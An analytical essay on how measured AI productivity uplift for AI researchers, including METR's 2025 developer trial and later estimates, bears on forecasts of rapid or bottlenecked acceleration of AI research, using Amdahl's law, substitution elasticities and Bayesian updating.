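# What measured AI uplift to researchers says about later acceleration of AI research

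## What is being measured and what is in dispute

AI uplift is the amount a person produces in a given time with AI, divided by the amount they would produce without it. An uplift of 1.0 means AI has no effect, 2.0 means it doubles output, and a value below 1.0 means it reduces output. Forecasters pay special attention to the uplift of the researchers and engineers who build AI systems, because better AI could help them build still better AI sooner. These gains could compound, and years of progress might arrive in months. People disagree about whether that will happen and about how relevant today's measurements are to the question.

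The disagreement sharpened in 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers by about a fifth. Many people took the result as evidence that AI research would not accelerate rapidly later. Others replied that early gains should be small even if research later accelerates abruptly, because the work that AI does not yet do limits the overall pace.

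As of December 2026, the figures no longer all look small. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But the trial timed people on single tasks, while the newer estimate tracks the ability of finished models, and converting one measure into the other takes a good deal of modelling.

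### From one task to the pace of progress

"Productivity" can mean at least five things in this debate, and the figures for them can differ more than tenfold. A hypothetical week of a researcher's work helps to distinguish them.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It divides AI research roughly into engineers' tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment and finding bugs, and scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting odd results and deciding which ideas deserve computing time. The imagined researcher does both. Before AI, she spent twenty of her forty hours on code: twelve on routine scripts and tests, and eight on delicate changes where an unnoticed mistake can ruin a long training run. She spent the other twenty thinking, reading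 results and talking to colleagues.

Now she gets an AI agent that lets her write the routine code five times faster and leaves the rest of her work unchanged. The twelve hours shrink to 2.4, so her old week fits into 30.4 hours and she has 9.6 to spare. She spends two of those on a dashboard for her experiments, which she would never have built by hand because it would have taken forty hours. She divides the remaining 7.6 hours among her usual tasks in the same proportions as before. Her colleagues all do much the same.

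| Quantity | What it compares, with AI and without | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on one task | Hours needed for the same task | 20x |
| Code produced | Amount of code per week | 3.25x |
| Researcher uplift | Value of a researcher's whole output per week | 1.3x |
| Research speedup | Rate of software progress at the laboratory | 1.16x |
| Pace of capability progress | Yearly gain in the measured ability of models | 1.1x |

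The 20x figure is for the dashboard, and it is probably the one she would mention to other people. The code count is lower because most of her code is still ordinary work. By the old measure, she now writes 65 hours' worth of code a week instead of 20, and 40 of those 65 hours' worth are for the dashboard.

Her total output rises far less. She does work that would once have taken her 50 hours, or one and a quarter of her old weeks. The dashboard adds only a little value, since she would have built it before if it had been worth much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considers a case in which such code is only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. At 5%, the dashboard's 40 hours count as two, which brings her total to 52 hours, compared with 40 in an old week. METR (2026), a May survey of AI users, tried to separate "speed" from "value" by asking about each in its own question. Speed figures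 are inflated when people take on extra tasks just because AI does them quickly.

Limited computing power lowers the figure further, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and working faster doesn't give them more of it. Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, offers a rough rule that research speedup is about researcher uplift to the power 0.55, times the growth in experiment compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a researcher uplift of 1.3 becomes a research speedup of about 1.16. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and researcher uplift doesn't speed up that part of progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so the speedup in overall AI progress is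 about 1.1 (2/3 × 1.16 + 1/3).

The same arithmetic converts a researcher uplift of 4 into a research speedup of about 2.15 and a pace of about 1.75. Greenblatt acknowledges that the exponents are uncertain. He finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible too, and with those values an uplift of 4 would mean a pace of roughly 1.35 or 2.1. Any single conversion between uplift and progress therefore depends on a choice of exponents that nobody has measured well.

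The definition of uplift matters as much as the exponents. Greenblatt defines researcher uplift as serial labour acceleration, which is how many times faster everyone would have to do everything, including meetings, for the company to be as well off without its AI tools as with them. Such a speedup is worth much more than multiplying the number of staff by the same factor, because the extra people would need to coordinate and would get in each other's way. Serial labour acceleration also differs from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Our researcher would count the dashboard at its full forty hours when estimating that, so her forty-hour week would contain ninety hours of work at her pace without AI, and she would report an uplift of 2.25 instead of 1.3.

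*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that the pace of AI progress has doubled and works backwards to the researcher uplift this implies. Since training compute supplies part of the progress, software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times its old rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of this AI caused. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researcher uplift must be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. A doubling in the pace of AI progress therefore implies much more uplift than a doubling in researchers' own speed.

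### Amdahl's law

The step from some faster tasks to a whole job follows a rule from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl put the argument forward in 1967, about computers that split part of a program among many processors. Let f be the automated share, meaning the fraction of the work, by pre-AI time, that AI does. Let s be the speedup on that share. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the remaining share still takes 1 − f and the automated share now takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speedup of the whole:

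S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For the imagined researcher, leaving the dashboard aside, f is 0.3 (twelve hours out of forty) and s is 5, so S = 1/(0.7 + 0.06), or about 1.3. A better agent would have helped her only slightly more. Even if it had written the routine code instantly, S would have been 1.43, because the other twenty-eight hours of work would have remained.

If s is unlimited, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − f), so the maximum speedup depends only on the share of work that isn't automated. The maximum is 2 when half the work is automated, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% automates only another 9% of the original work but raises the maximum tenfold. The case for thinking that a small gain today might precede a large one rests entirely on this effect, and it also requires s to be large. If AI is only five times faster than people at the work it automates, automating 99%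 of the work gives a speedup of 4.8, and automating all of it gives 5.

The law rests on two assumptions, and AI research may not satisfy either. It takes the mix of tasks as fixed. If automation creates new kinds of work that only people can do, the remaining share grows back and the true gain falls below the formula. It also takes every task as necessary in fixed proportion, so that twice the code is useless without twice the thinking. Kwa compares this case to left and right shoes, and the opposite case to butter and margarine. Economists place such cases on a scale with the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number for how well more of one input makes up for a lack of another. In Kwa's model, researcher uplift U (with f now the share of time that used to go to coding, s the speedup on coding, and no help from AI on anything else) is

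U = [f·s^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is zero, the shoes case, this becomes Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, it becomes s^f, which grows without limit as s rises. A researcher who used to spend half her time coding, and who now codes eight times faster, gains a factor of 1.8 under Amdahl's law and 2.8 at σ = 1, because she can use more code in places where she used to think harder or run fewer checks. So for a given f and s, Amdahl's law gives the lowest uplift that a fixed mix of tasks allows, if people divide their time sensibly.

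### The feedback loop

So far f and s have been fixed numbers, but AI research changes them, and that is the reason to expect acceleration. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems get better and faster at research, which amounts to a larger research workforce, and that workforce builds still better AI systems. Chip design has a similar loop, since better chips run better design tools, but new chips take years and require factories. Most of the argument concerns software because a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once.

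In terms of the formula, each turn of the loop pushes f and s up, which brings the next turn sooner. Chan and colleagues name four things that push the other way:

- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and extra researchers duplicate each other's work.
- Experiments need compute and training needs data, and neither grows just because the researchers are faster.
- Some tasks may resist automation.
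- Some processes take a long time whoever runs them. A frontier training run can last three months or more.

The resistant tasks and the slow processes are bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl described. Scarce compute can be one too, if experiments and labour are strict complements. Under Greenblatt's rule, however, scarce compute reduces the speedup without capping it, so a tenfold researcher uplift still speeds up research by a factor of about 3.5. Diminishing returns are a separate constraint that could hold progress back even if machines did every task.

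In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider how much a fully automated laboratory would gain by imagining a slower one. Their hypothetical AI company has the same total compute as a real one, but far fewer researchers and much less working time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to find far fewer new algorithms than the real one should also expect a company with a huge number of fast automated researchers to find far more.

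The exercise is useful, but a large loss from slower work doesn't imply a large gain from faster work. A restaurant with one oven suffers badly if its cooks work at a tenth of normal speed, but gains little if they work at ten times normal speed. Present-day laboratories could likewise be near the point where experiment compute, rather than labour, limits progress. Estimating the gain from faster labour would require knowing how well labour and compute substitute for each other far outside the range anyone has observed.

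### Three views of what comes next

People's expectations fall into three broad groups, depending on which of these forces they think will dominate. *Abrupt acceleration* is the view that the research speedup will stay small until AI does nearly all research, then multiply within about a year. *Smooth acceleration* is the view that the speedup will keep growing as automation spreads, with no sudden jump. *Lasting bottleneck* is the view that the speedup will level off because AI cannot do some of the work or because compute is scarce.

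The difference between abrupt and smooth is largely a difference about substitution. Suppose that AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than people, and that the share rises steadily. Kwa's formula then gives quite different paths to the same end point:

| Automated share | Researcher uplift, fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Researcher uplift, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 |
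| 0.9 | 9.2 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |

In the fixed-proportions column, automation advances at an even rate, and the jump comes from the arithmetic rather than from a sudden change in the technology. With σ = 1 the gains show up early, so a small uplift at a large automated share would count heavily against σ = 1 but would match the fixed-proportions column. Someone who expects a lasting bottleneck can accept either column and deny that the automated share will ever reach the bottom row.

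Participants in the CSET workshop had four pictures of the future in mind, and Toner and colleagues found that people talked past each other until someone spelled these out. In the *explosion* picture, AI takes over a growing fraction of research, and the boost rises from about 20% to 10x, 100x and 1000x as each bottleneck is overcome. In the *fizzle* picture, automation also spreads, but the research yields too little for the gains to keep compounding, and capabilities plateau fairly early. In the *Amdahl's law* picture, AI automates only certain areas, such as coding and running experiments, while people still devise the research programmes and set the pace. In the *expanding pie* picture, progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people stay central even if things move very fast.

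These do not match the three views one to one. The explosion covers both abrupt and smooth acceleration, since a boost can reach 1000x either way. The Amdahl picture is the simplest case of a lasting bottleneck, and a fizzle caused by scarce compute is another. A fizzle caused by a lack of new ideas is a different objection, about how much research effort yields. The expanding pie could look like smooth acceleration with people still involved, if the new human tasks stay small, or be a lasting bottleneck, if new tasks grow as fast as the old ones disappear.

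The most and the least dramatic views both rely on Amdahl's law. Saying that AI does not yet speed up a small share of research is different from saying that some share will always remain, and the law does not determine which claim is true. People who expect abrupt acceleration use it to explain why the early numbers are unimpressive. Dramatic forecasts have accompanied small early numbers for some time. For example, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the boost to researchers at the leading companies at perhaps 3–30%.

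Critics use Amdahl's law to argue that large speedups will never happen. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticizes a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By the essay's tally of the group's own estimates, reaching superintelligence would take well over a century with no growth in compute and no help from AI tools. The scenario shortens that time by assuming that AI speeds up research by 1.03x to 1.3x at the time of writing, 5x once AI outdoes the best human coders, 25x with a superhuman AI researcher, 250x with a superintelligent one, and 2000x at the highest stage. Under Amdahl's law, a single task that AI can't speed up much could limit the overall speedup to a modest figure.

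*Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* replies that the scenario's milestones already include the tasks that are hardest to automate, because a "superhuman coder" has to beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest. That seems to be the right reading of the definitions, and it answers the charge that the forecasters forgot about bottlenecks. But including those tasks makes the milestones harder to reach, so the dispute shifts from how large the speedup is once AI can do everything to how long the last few tasks will take to automate.

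Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this in advance, because both camps can readily explain evidence against their view. When AI models in 2025 were poor at using a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists could blame clumsy software that would soon be fixed. As the share of automated tasks rises, optimists expect AI to automate the rest in turn. Sceptics answer that AI took the easy tasks first, those with a clear description and a quick way to check the result, and that rapid progress through them only means AI will sooner reach the tasks where progress stalls.

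## How far a small uplift figure should change one's mind

Both camps can explain a small uplift figure, but it may still be evidence for one over the other. The strength of that evidence depends on how confidently each camp should have expected a small figure, which depends on how much of the research AI was doing at the time.

### The argument in steps

Someone who still expects an abrupt acceleration after the 2025 trial can argue as follows:

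1. If AI research is going to accelerate abruptly, uplift will stay small for as long as AI does only a small share of the work.
2. AI did only a small share of the work when METR ran its trial.
3. So people who expected abrupt acceleration should have expected a small figure, almost as confidently as people who expected a lasting bottleneck.
4. A result favours one view over another only to the extent that it was more probable under that view.
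5. So the small figure should barely change anyone's mind about which view is right.

Step 4 is ordinary probability theory. Step 1 applies Amdahl's law, which assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

Step 2 is a factual claim, and it seems to hold for the trial. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own account that AI was doing 1% of the company's research work with no more than high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. The developers in the trial didn't work at Anthropic, but their tools dated from about a year before that rise began.

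The claim is less certain for later measurements. The 26% also probably underestimates AI's contribution, because it leaves out work that people and AI do together. If a researcher prompts an agent every few minutes and finishes in half the usual time, that work isn't counted in the 26%.

This share comes from ratings of research tasks, not from an uplift figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff sorted the company's model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Inferring a low automated share from a low uplift, and then using that share to explain the low uplift, would be circular.

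### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that someone gives a 50% chance to abrupt acceleration and a 50% chance to a lasting bottleneck, leaving smooth acceleration aside for the moment. Before any trial, they would have put the probability of a small uplift figure at 0.8 if abrupt acceleration is right and at 0.9 if the lasting bottleneck is right. (All these numbers are invented.) A trial then finds a small figure. By Bayes' rule, their new belief in abrupt acceleration is

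(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47

If the chance of measuring a small uplift is 90% when the bottleneck on AI research is lasting and 80% when it is temporary, then a small uplift figure should lower the probability of a temporary bottleneck only slightly. Someone who started at 50% would go down to 47%, someone who started at 80% to 78%, and someone who started at 10% to 9%. The changes are small because the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one view than under another, is only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, in favour of the lasting bottleneck.

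The result changes a lot if the first probability does. Keeping the starting belief at 50% and the bottleneck probability at 0.9:

| Probability of a small figure if abrupt acceleration is right | Belief in abrupt acceleration afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 5% |

The lower rows apply to someone who thought in early 2025 that AI was already doing most of the work, or that any useful AI would show up in productivity right away. The trial was strong evidence against either view, so that person should have changed their mind. Two people who both expect abrupt acceleration can therefore read the same trial and rightly update by very different amounts.

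The 0.8 also has to be the figure the person would have given before seeing the result. Once a result is in, people can easily feel that they expected it all along, and anyone who in fact expected large gains in 2025 could abuse the argument.

The trial found a slowdown, which is more surprising than a small gain. Amdahl's law doesn't predict a slowdown, but people who expected a lasting bottleneck had no particular reason to expect one either. How far the result should change one's mind depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two views. If a slowdown had a probability of 0.08 under one view and 0.09 under the other, belief in the former would again fall from 50% to 47%. The result is a good reason to distrust developers' impressions of their own speed, but not much of a reason to prefer one long-run view to another.

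Adding smooth acceleration back can even reverse the direction of the update. Suppose the three views start at a third each, and the probability of a small figure is 0.8 under abrupt acceleration, 0.9 under a lasting bottleneck and 0.5 under smooth acceleration. The last probability is lowest because more of the gains should come early if acceleration is smooth. After a small figure, belief in abrupt acceleration rises from 33% to 36%, belief in a lasting bottleneck rises to 41%, and belief in smooth acceleration falls to 23%. So the trial could make someone less confident that AI research will speed up greatly (from 67% to 59%) and more confident that any great speedup would be abrupt.

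### Three paths that begin alike

Larger figures can be uninformative for the same reason. The three invented histories below show the remaining share, which is the fraction of research that AI doesn't do, at four successive dates, with researcher uplift in brackets. I assume that AI's share takes no time and that tasks combine in fixed proportions, so uplift is one divided by the remaining share.

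| Path | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt acceleration | 0.8 (1.25x) | 0.5 (2x) | 0.1 (10x) | 0.01 (100x) |
| Smooth acceleration | 0.8 (1.25x) | 0.5 (2x) | 0.32 (3.1x) | 0.2 (5x) |
| Lasting bottleneck | 0.8 (1.25x) | 0.5 (2x) | 0.4 (2.5x) | 0.36 (2.8x) |

At the second date uplift is 2 on every path, so even a perfect measurement of it would have a Bayes factor of 1 and wouldn't favor any path over another. Knowing the trend doesn't help, because the paths also agree at the first date. After the second date, uplift on the smooth path keeps growing by a factor of about 1.6 per step. On the bottleneck path, each fall in the remaining share is smaller than the last. If that pattern continued, the share would settle at one third and uplift would never pass 3.

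At the third date, researcher uplift is 10 on the abrupt path, 3.1 on the smooth path and 2.5 on the bottleneck path. The smooth and bottleneck paths are still hard to tell apart. The abrupt path is obvious, though limited compute would make it less so. Under Greenblatt's rule for converting researcher uplift into research speedup, the three figures become 3.5, 1.9 and 1.7.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before has the same difficulty. The estimate is of the pace of capability progress. Cotra's conversion puts the researcher uplift behind it at 4 to 9, but one could redraw the three paths so that they separate only after uplift reaches 4, or 9. If AI caused the doubling, that rules out any version of the lasting bottleneck in which the gains stop sooner, but it doesn't show whether the next doubling will take a few months or never come.

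There is a general mathematical reason why early data can be so unhelpful, which the philosopher Toby Ord sets out in a paper on runaway growth in AI. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, an equation for growth can contain a term that starts very small and eventually dominates. The standard example is exponential growth with a slight drag from overcrowding:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

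When A is a hundredth of the ceiling K, the drag reduces the growth rate by only 1%, and someone fitting a curve to noisy data would miss it. When A reaches K, growth stops. The hidden term in Ord's example slows growth, as the lasting bottleneck would, but a term that speeds growth up could go unnoticed in the same way.

A 2026 blog post, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, gives a further reason that is specific to research. Current rates of progress reveal little about how hard it will be to discover more advanced ideas that nobody has looked for yet. The post therefore predicts that only fairly weak evidence will arrive before a takeoff. That seems right about returns to research effort, but perhaps too pessimistic about evidence on which tasks AI can do, which people can check directly.

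### What partial automation should already show

The examples so far have assumed that research requires its tasks in fixed proportions. If tasks can substitute for one another, gains come earlier, and the question is how large they could be when a given share of tasks is automated.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, proves a ceiling on how large the gains can be. With f as the automated share and σ as the elasticity of substitution (below 1), researchers with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks can produce at most

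(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what they would produce alone. Kwa's formula for researcher uplift gives the same expression when AI's speed on its share has no limit. At σ = 0 it reduces to 1/(1 − f), the limit in Amdahl's law. Some values:

| Automated share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 370 |

Tadepalli takes a baseline of 0.61 from an existing economic model of AI automation, but allows values from 0 to 0.83. Automating half the work could raise output by at most a factor of 2 at the low end of that range, and by a factor of nearly 60 at the high end. Economists have so far mostly taken the value they use for this parameter from studies of other subjects.

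A large uplift figure is easier to interpret than a small one. If AI did half the work and gave no help with the rest, an uplift of 3 would rule out fixed proportions, which cap uplift at 2. An uplift of 1.9 would have at least two explanations. Tasks might combine in fixed proportions, with AI 20 times faster than people at its share, or the elasticity of substitution (σ) might be 0.5, with AI only 5 times faster. Kwa's formula gives 1.9 in both cases. To learn about substitution from a modest uplift, one needs a separate measurement of how fast AI is at the work it has taken over, including the time people spend checking its output.

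Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reaches much the same ceiling with a different model. The model, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025), covers research in any field. In it, the progress made per dollar of spending depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, which Jones calls θ. A θ of −1 is the same as a σ of 0.5.

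With θ at −1, and a third of research spending already going to things other than labour, Jones works out what would happen if machines became unlimitedly productive:

- If they took over 25% of the tasks that people now do, progress could speed up by a factor of 4 at most.
- If they took over 90%, the limit would be 225.
- A tenfold speedup would require them to take over about half, however clever they were.

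These multiples are 2.25 times the ones Tadepalli's formula gives for the same shares (1.8 for a quarter of the work and 100 for nine tenths). The whole difference comes from Jones's assumption that the machines already in use also become infinitely productive.

Jones has some evidence that bottlenecks in research are strong. Ahmadpoor and Jones had earlier estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, using differences in who worked on each project, and the median was about −1. Those estimates concern people working with people, so they may not carry over to people working with AI. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy correspondingly better. This example is more persuasive, but it supports abrupt acceleration as much as a lasting bottleneck, because on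 both views vast improvements in some tasks have modest effects while other tasks remain.

Jones places Amdahl's law at θ = −1, or σ = 0.5, whereas the formulas above place it at σ = 0. The difference is whether people reallocate their time. At σ = 0.5, if AI makes half the tasks instantaneous and people keep dividing their hours as before, output doubles, as in Amdahl's law. If they move the freed hours to the tasks that AI can't do, output quadruples. So an uplift figure measured soon after a new tool arrives, before people have changed how they work, could be half of what the same tool will eventually give. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from early trials, whatever one thinks about acceleration.

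The figures from autumn 2026 allow a rough check on fixed proportions, because there are now separate estimates for the automated share and for uplift at the same company. With an automated share of 26%, the ceiling is 1.35 at σ = 0, 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 2.2 at σ = 0.61. Cotra's conversion of METR's estimate gives a researcher uplift of at least 4. These don't fit together as they stand. There are three ways to reconcile them:

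- AI may also speed up the other 74% of the work, where people are still closely involved. Under fixed proportions, people would have to get through that work about three times as fast as they used to.
- Tasks may substitute for one another more easily than Tadepalli's baseline allows, with σ at nearly 0.8.
- The conversion from pace to uplift may give too high a figure.

The first seems the most likely to matter, because the 26% excludes so much supervised use of AI, but nobody has published the measurement that would confirm it. Until someone does, the doubling in pace is not good evidence for easy substitution. It does show that gains can stop being small while the share of unsupervised work is still low, so people who expect abrupt acceleration can no longer treat a low share as a guarantee of low uplift.

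### When small figures start to count

A single low measurement can prove a forecast wrong if the forecast names a date and a number. If a forecaster said that researcher uplift would reach 3 by the end of 2026, and a good measurement then showed 1.3, the forecast was wrong. Amdahl's law doesn't excuse the error, because the forecaster should have allowed for it when choosing the number. The forecaster could still expect abrupt acceleration later, but should trust the reasoning behind the original date less.

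Without a date, small readings count for more as the automated share grows. Suppose that the research speedup stays below 1.5 while AI takes over more and more of the work. Someone who thinks that scarce compute or newly created human tasks will hold research back would have expected this all along, with a probability of, say, 0.9 each time. Someone who expects abrupt acceleration would find it increasingly hard to explain. With invented probabilities for that view, and a starting belief of 50%:

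| Automated share at the time of the reading | Probability of a speedup below 1.5 under abrupt acceleration | Belief in abrupt acceleration after this and all earlier readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2% |

The first reading has little effect on the belief, while the last two have a large effect. The calculation treats each reading as independent evidence, which is reasonable if a year and several generations of models separate them. Four trials of the same tools in the same month would provide little more evidence than one. It would take about six independent readings with the Bayes factor in the first row to lower the belief from one half to one third.

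The *change* in uplift may be more informative than its level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining when AI systems alone are enough to make progress speed up, without any growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. Its test depends on how much extra research effort each improvement in AI brings.

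The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Raising the index by one point takes about a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given level of ability with correspondingly less training compute. Past data suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. If so, research inputs have to grow by about 15% for every 15% gain in efficiency just to keep progress steady. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research inputs by more than 15%.

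For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the sixteen points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume uplift was about 1 at the start, and for the end they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The true figure is probably lower still, because the engineers very likely overestimated their uplift and because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

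The recent rate of increase could still be higher than the average over sixteen points. If uplift had stayed at 1 for the first eight points and then risen to 4 over the last eight, the recent rate would be about 17% a point, which is above the threshold. The paper gives no evidence for that pattern, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

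On this account, a laboratory with an uplift of 1.3 that grows 20% with each point on the index is closer to self-sustaining acceleration than one with an uplift of 4 that grows 5%. A single trial can't show which laboratory is closer. Two trials of the same kind of work, using models a known distance apart on the index, would be much more useful, although researchers would still need to convert faster work into research effort.

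Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that acceleration lasts, either. Cunningham and colleagues also model "growth spurts", in which AI improves some algorithms but not others. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Progress is rapid until the other accounts for nearly all the cost, and then it stalls. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. A burst of rising uplift could therefore be followed by either a bottleneck or an explosion.

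### Whether anything could refute the argument

Abrupt acceleration is compatible with a small uplift figure now and a large one later, but not with a small figure once AI does a large share of the work. Suppose AI did 90% of the work, ten times faster than people. With a fixed mix of tasks, Amdahl's law would put uplift at 5.3 or more. A measured uplift of 1.5 would then contradict the explanation that people who expect abrupt acceleration give for today's small figures.

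People who expect an abrupt acceleration would have only one reply, that the mix of work had changed because automation kept creating new work for people. This is the "expanding pie" from the CSET workshop. Anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that the share of work left to people is heading to zero, and with it most of the reason to expect an abrupt acceleration.

People who expect a lasting bottleneck can explain away contrary results just as easily, by attributing any large gain to easy tasks and saying that the hard ones are still to come. Their view is refutable only if they name either the level at which the speedup will stop or the tasks that AI will keep failing at. In the invented example, a measured uplift of 5 would refute the path that levels off at 3.

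The workshop's finding that each camp can explain away contrary evidence is a real difficulty. Toner and colleagues add that if nobody has yet seen a major bottleneck, it is hard to know whether there is none or whether one exists but hasn't taken effect yet. But a result still favours the camp that thought it more likely beforehand, even if the other camp can explain it afterwards. Suppose optimists had given a 30% chance that AI models would have trouble with a mouse and keyboard, and sceptics had given 90%. The trouble the models did have would then favour the sceptics by a factor of 3. The optimists' explanation, clumsy software, was already part of their 30%, so offering it later doesn't change that factor. The workshop's finding is therefore a reason for people to write down their probabilities in advance.

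The timing of the evidence is a harder problem. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. They warn that progress on the upper rungs may barely show until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest watching how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. Steady progress would be evidence against a lasting bottleneck, while a long halt before AI can come up with ideas would suggest there is one. Uplift figures can't replace this evidence, because the same figure could result from complete mastery of engineering alone or from modest help on all four rungs.

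### When full automation comes, and what follows it

A small uplift figure is mainly evidence about when AI will do nearly all AI research. It is weaker evidence about what will happen to the pace of progress after that. Many people who argued about the 2025 trial confused these two questions.

The earlier Bayes example shows this if one splits abrupt acceleration into "soon" and "later", starting at 25% each, with the lasting bottleneck at 50%. A small figure has a probability of 0.65 if abrupt acceleration is coming soon, since uplift might already have started to rise, and 0.95 if it is coming later. These average to the original 0.8. After a small figure, "soon" falls from 25% to 19% and "later" rises from 25% to 28%. The total for abrupt acceleration is 47%, as before, but noticeably more of it now falls on later dates. It was therefore reasonable to lengthen one's timelines somewhat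 because of the trial, but concluding that full automation would have little effect required evidence the trial didn't contain.

Work on the second question often takes full automation as given. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden define a level of AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and they simulate progress only from the moment a company deploys it. Progress after that depends largely on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, meaning whether the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. A trial that times people on coding tasks doesn't measure these returns.

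Tadepalli's simulations give some idea of which measurements would help. In the model, AI research can sustain its own acceleration only if two things improve fast enough: the share of tasks that AI can do, and its efficiency, meaning the amount of research it can do on those tasks per unit of computing power. The slower of the two limits the acceleration. Each has a rate of return that must exceed 1. The baseline estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is likelier to fall short. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws.

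In this model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Learning the elasticity of substitution would remove 2%, and learning how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing would remove almost none. Researcher uplift isn't among the inputs. On these estimates, substitution matters very little for whether acceleration eventually sustains itself, although it matters a great deal for interpreting today's uplift. The model leaves out experiment compute, which many people consider the most serious bottleneck, so the ranking of the inputs deserves more attention than the 49% figure, and a fuller model might change the ranking too.

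Forecasters seem to have doubts about both questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasting experts estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Their estimates went up to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. Some of the remaining doubt may have been about how soon full automation would come, since AI could succeed at month-long projects without automating all research. But that success would be far stronger evidence of automation than any uplift figure from 2025, and the forecasters still thought such a speedup unlikely.

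## Randomised trials of developers

Someone who finishes a task with AI can't observe how long it would have taken without it. Randomised trials address this by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI, then comparing the average times. METR's 2025 trial is the best known, though the AI tools it tested are now long out of date.

### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from open-source projects that averaged over a million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features that they wanted to work on anyway.

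Each developer listed tasks of up to about two hours and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their hours, including time spent on changes after review, and usually recorded their screens so that METR could check whether they had followed the rules. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

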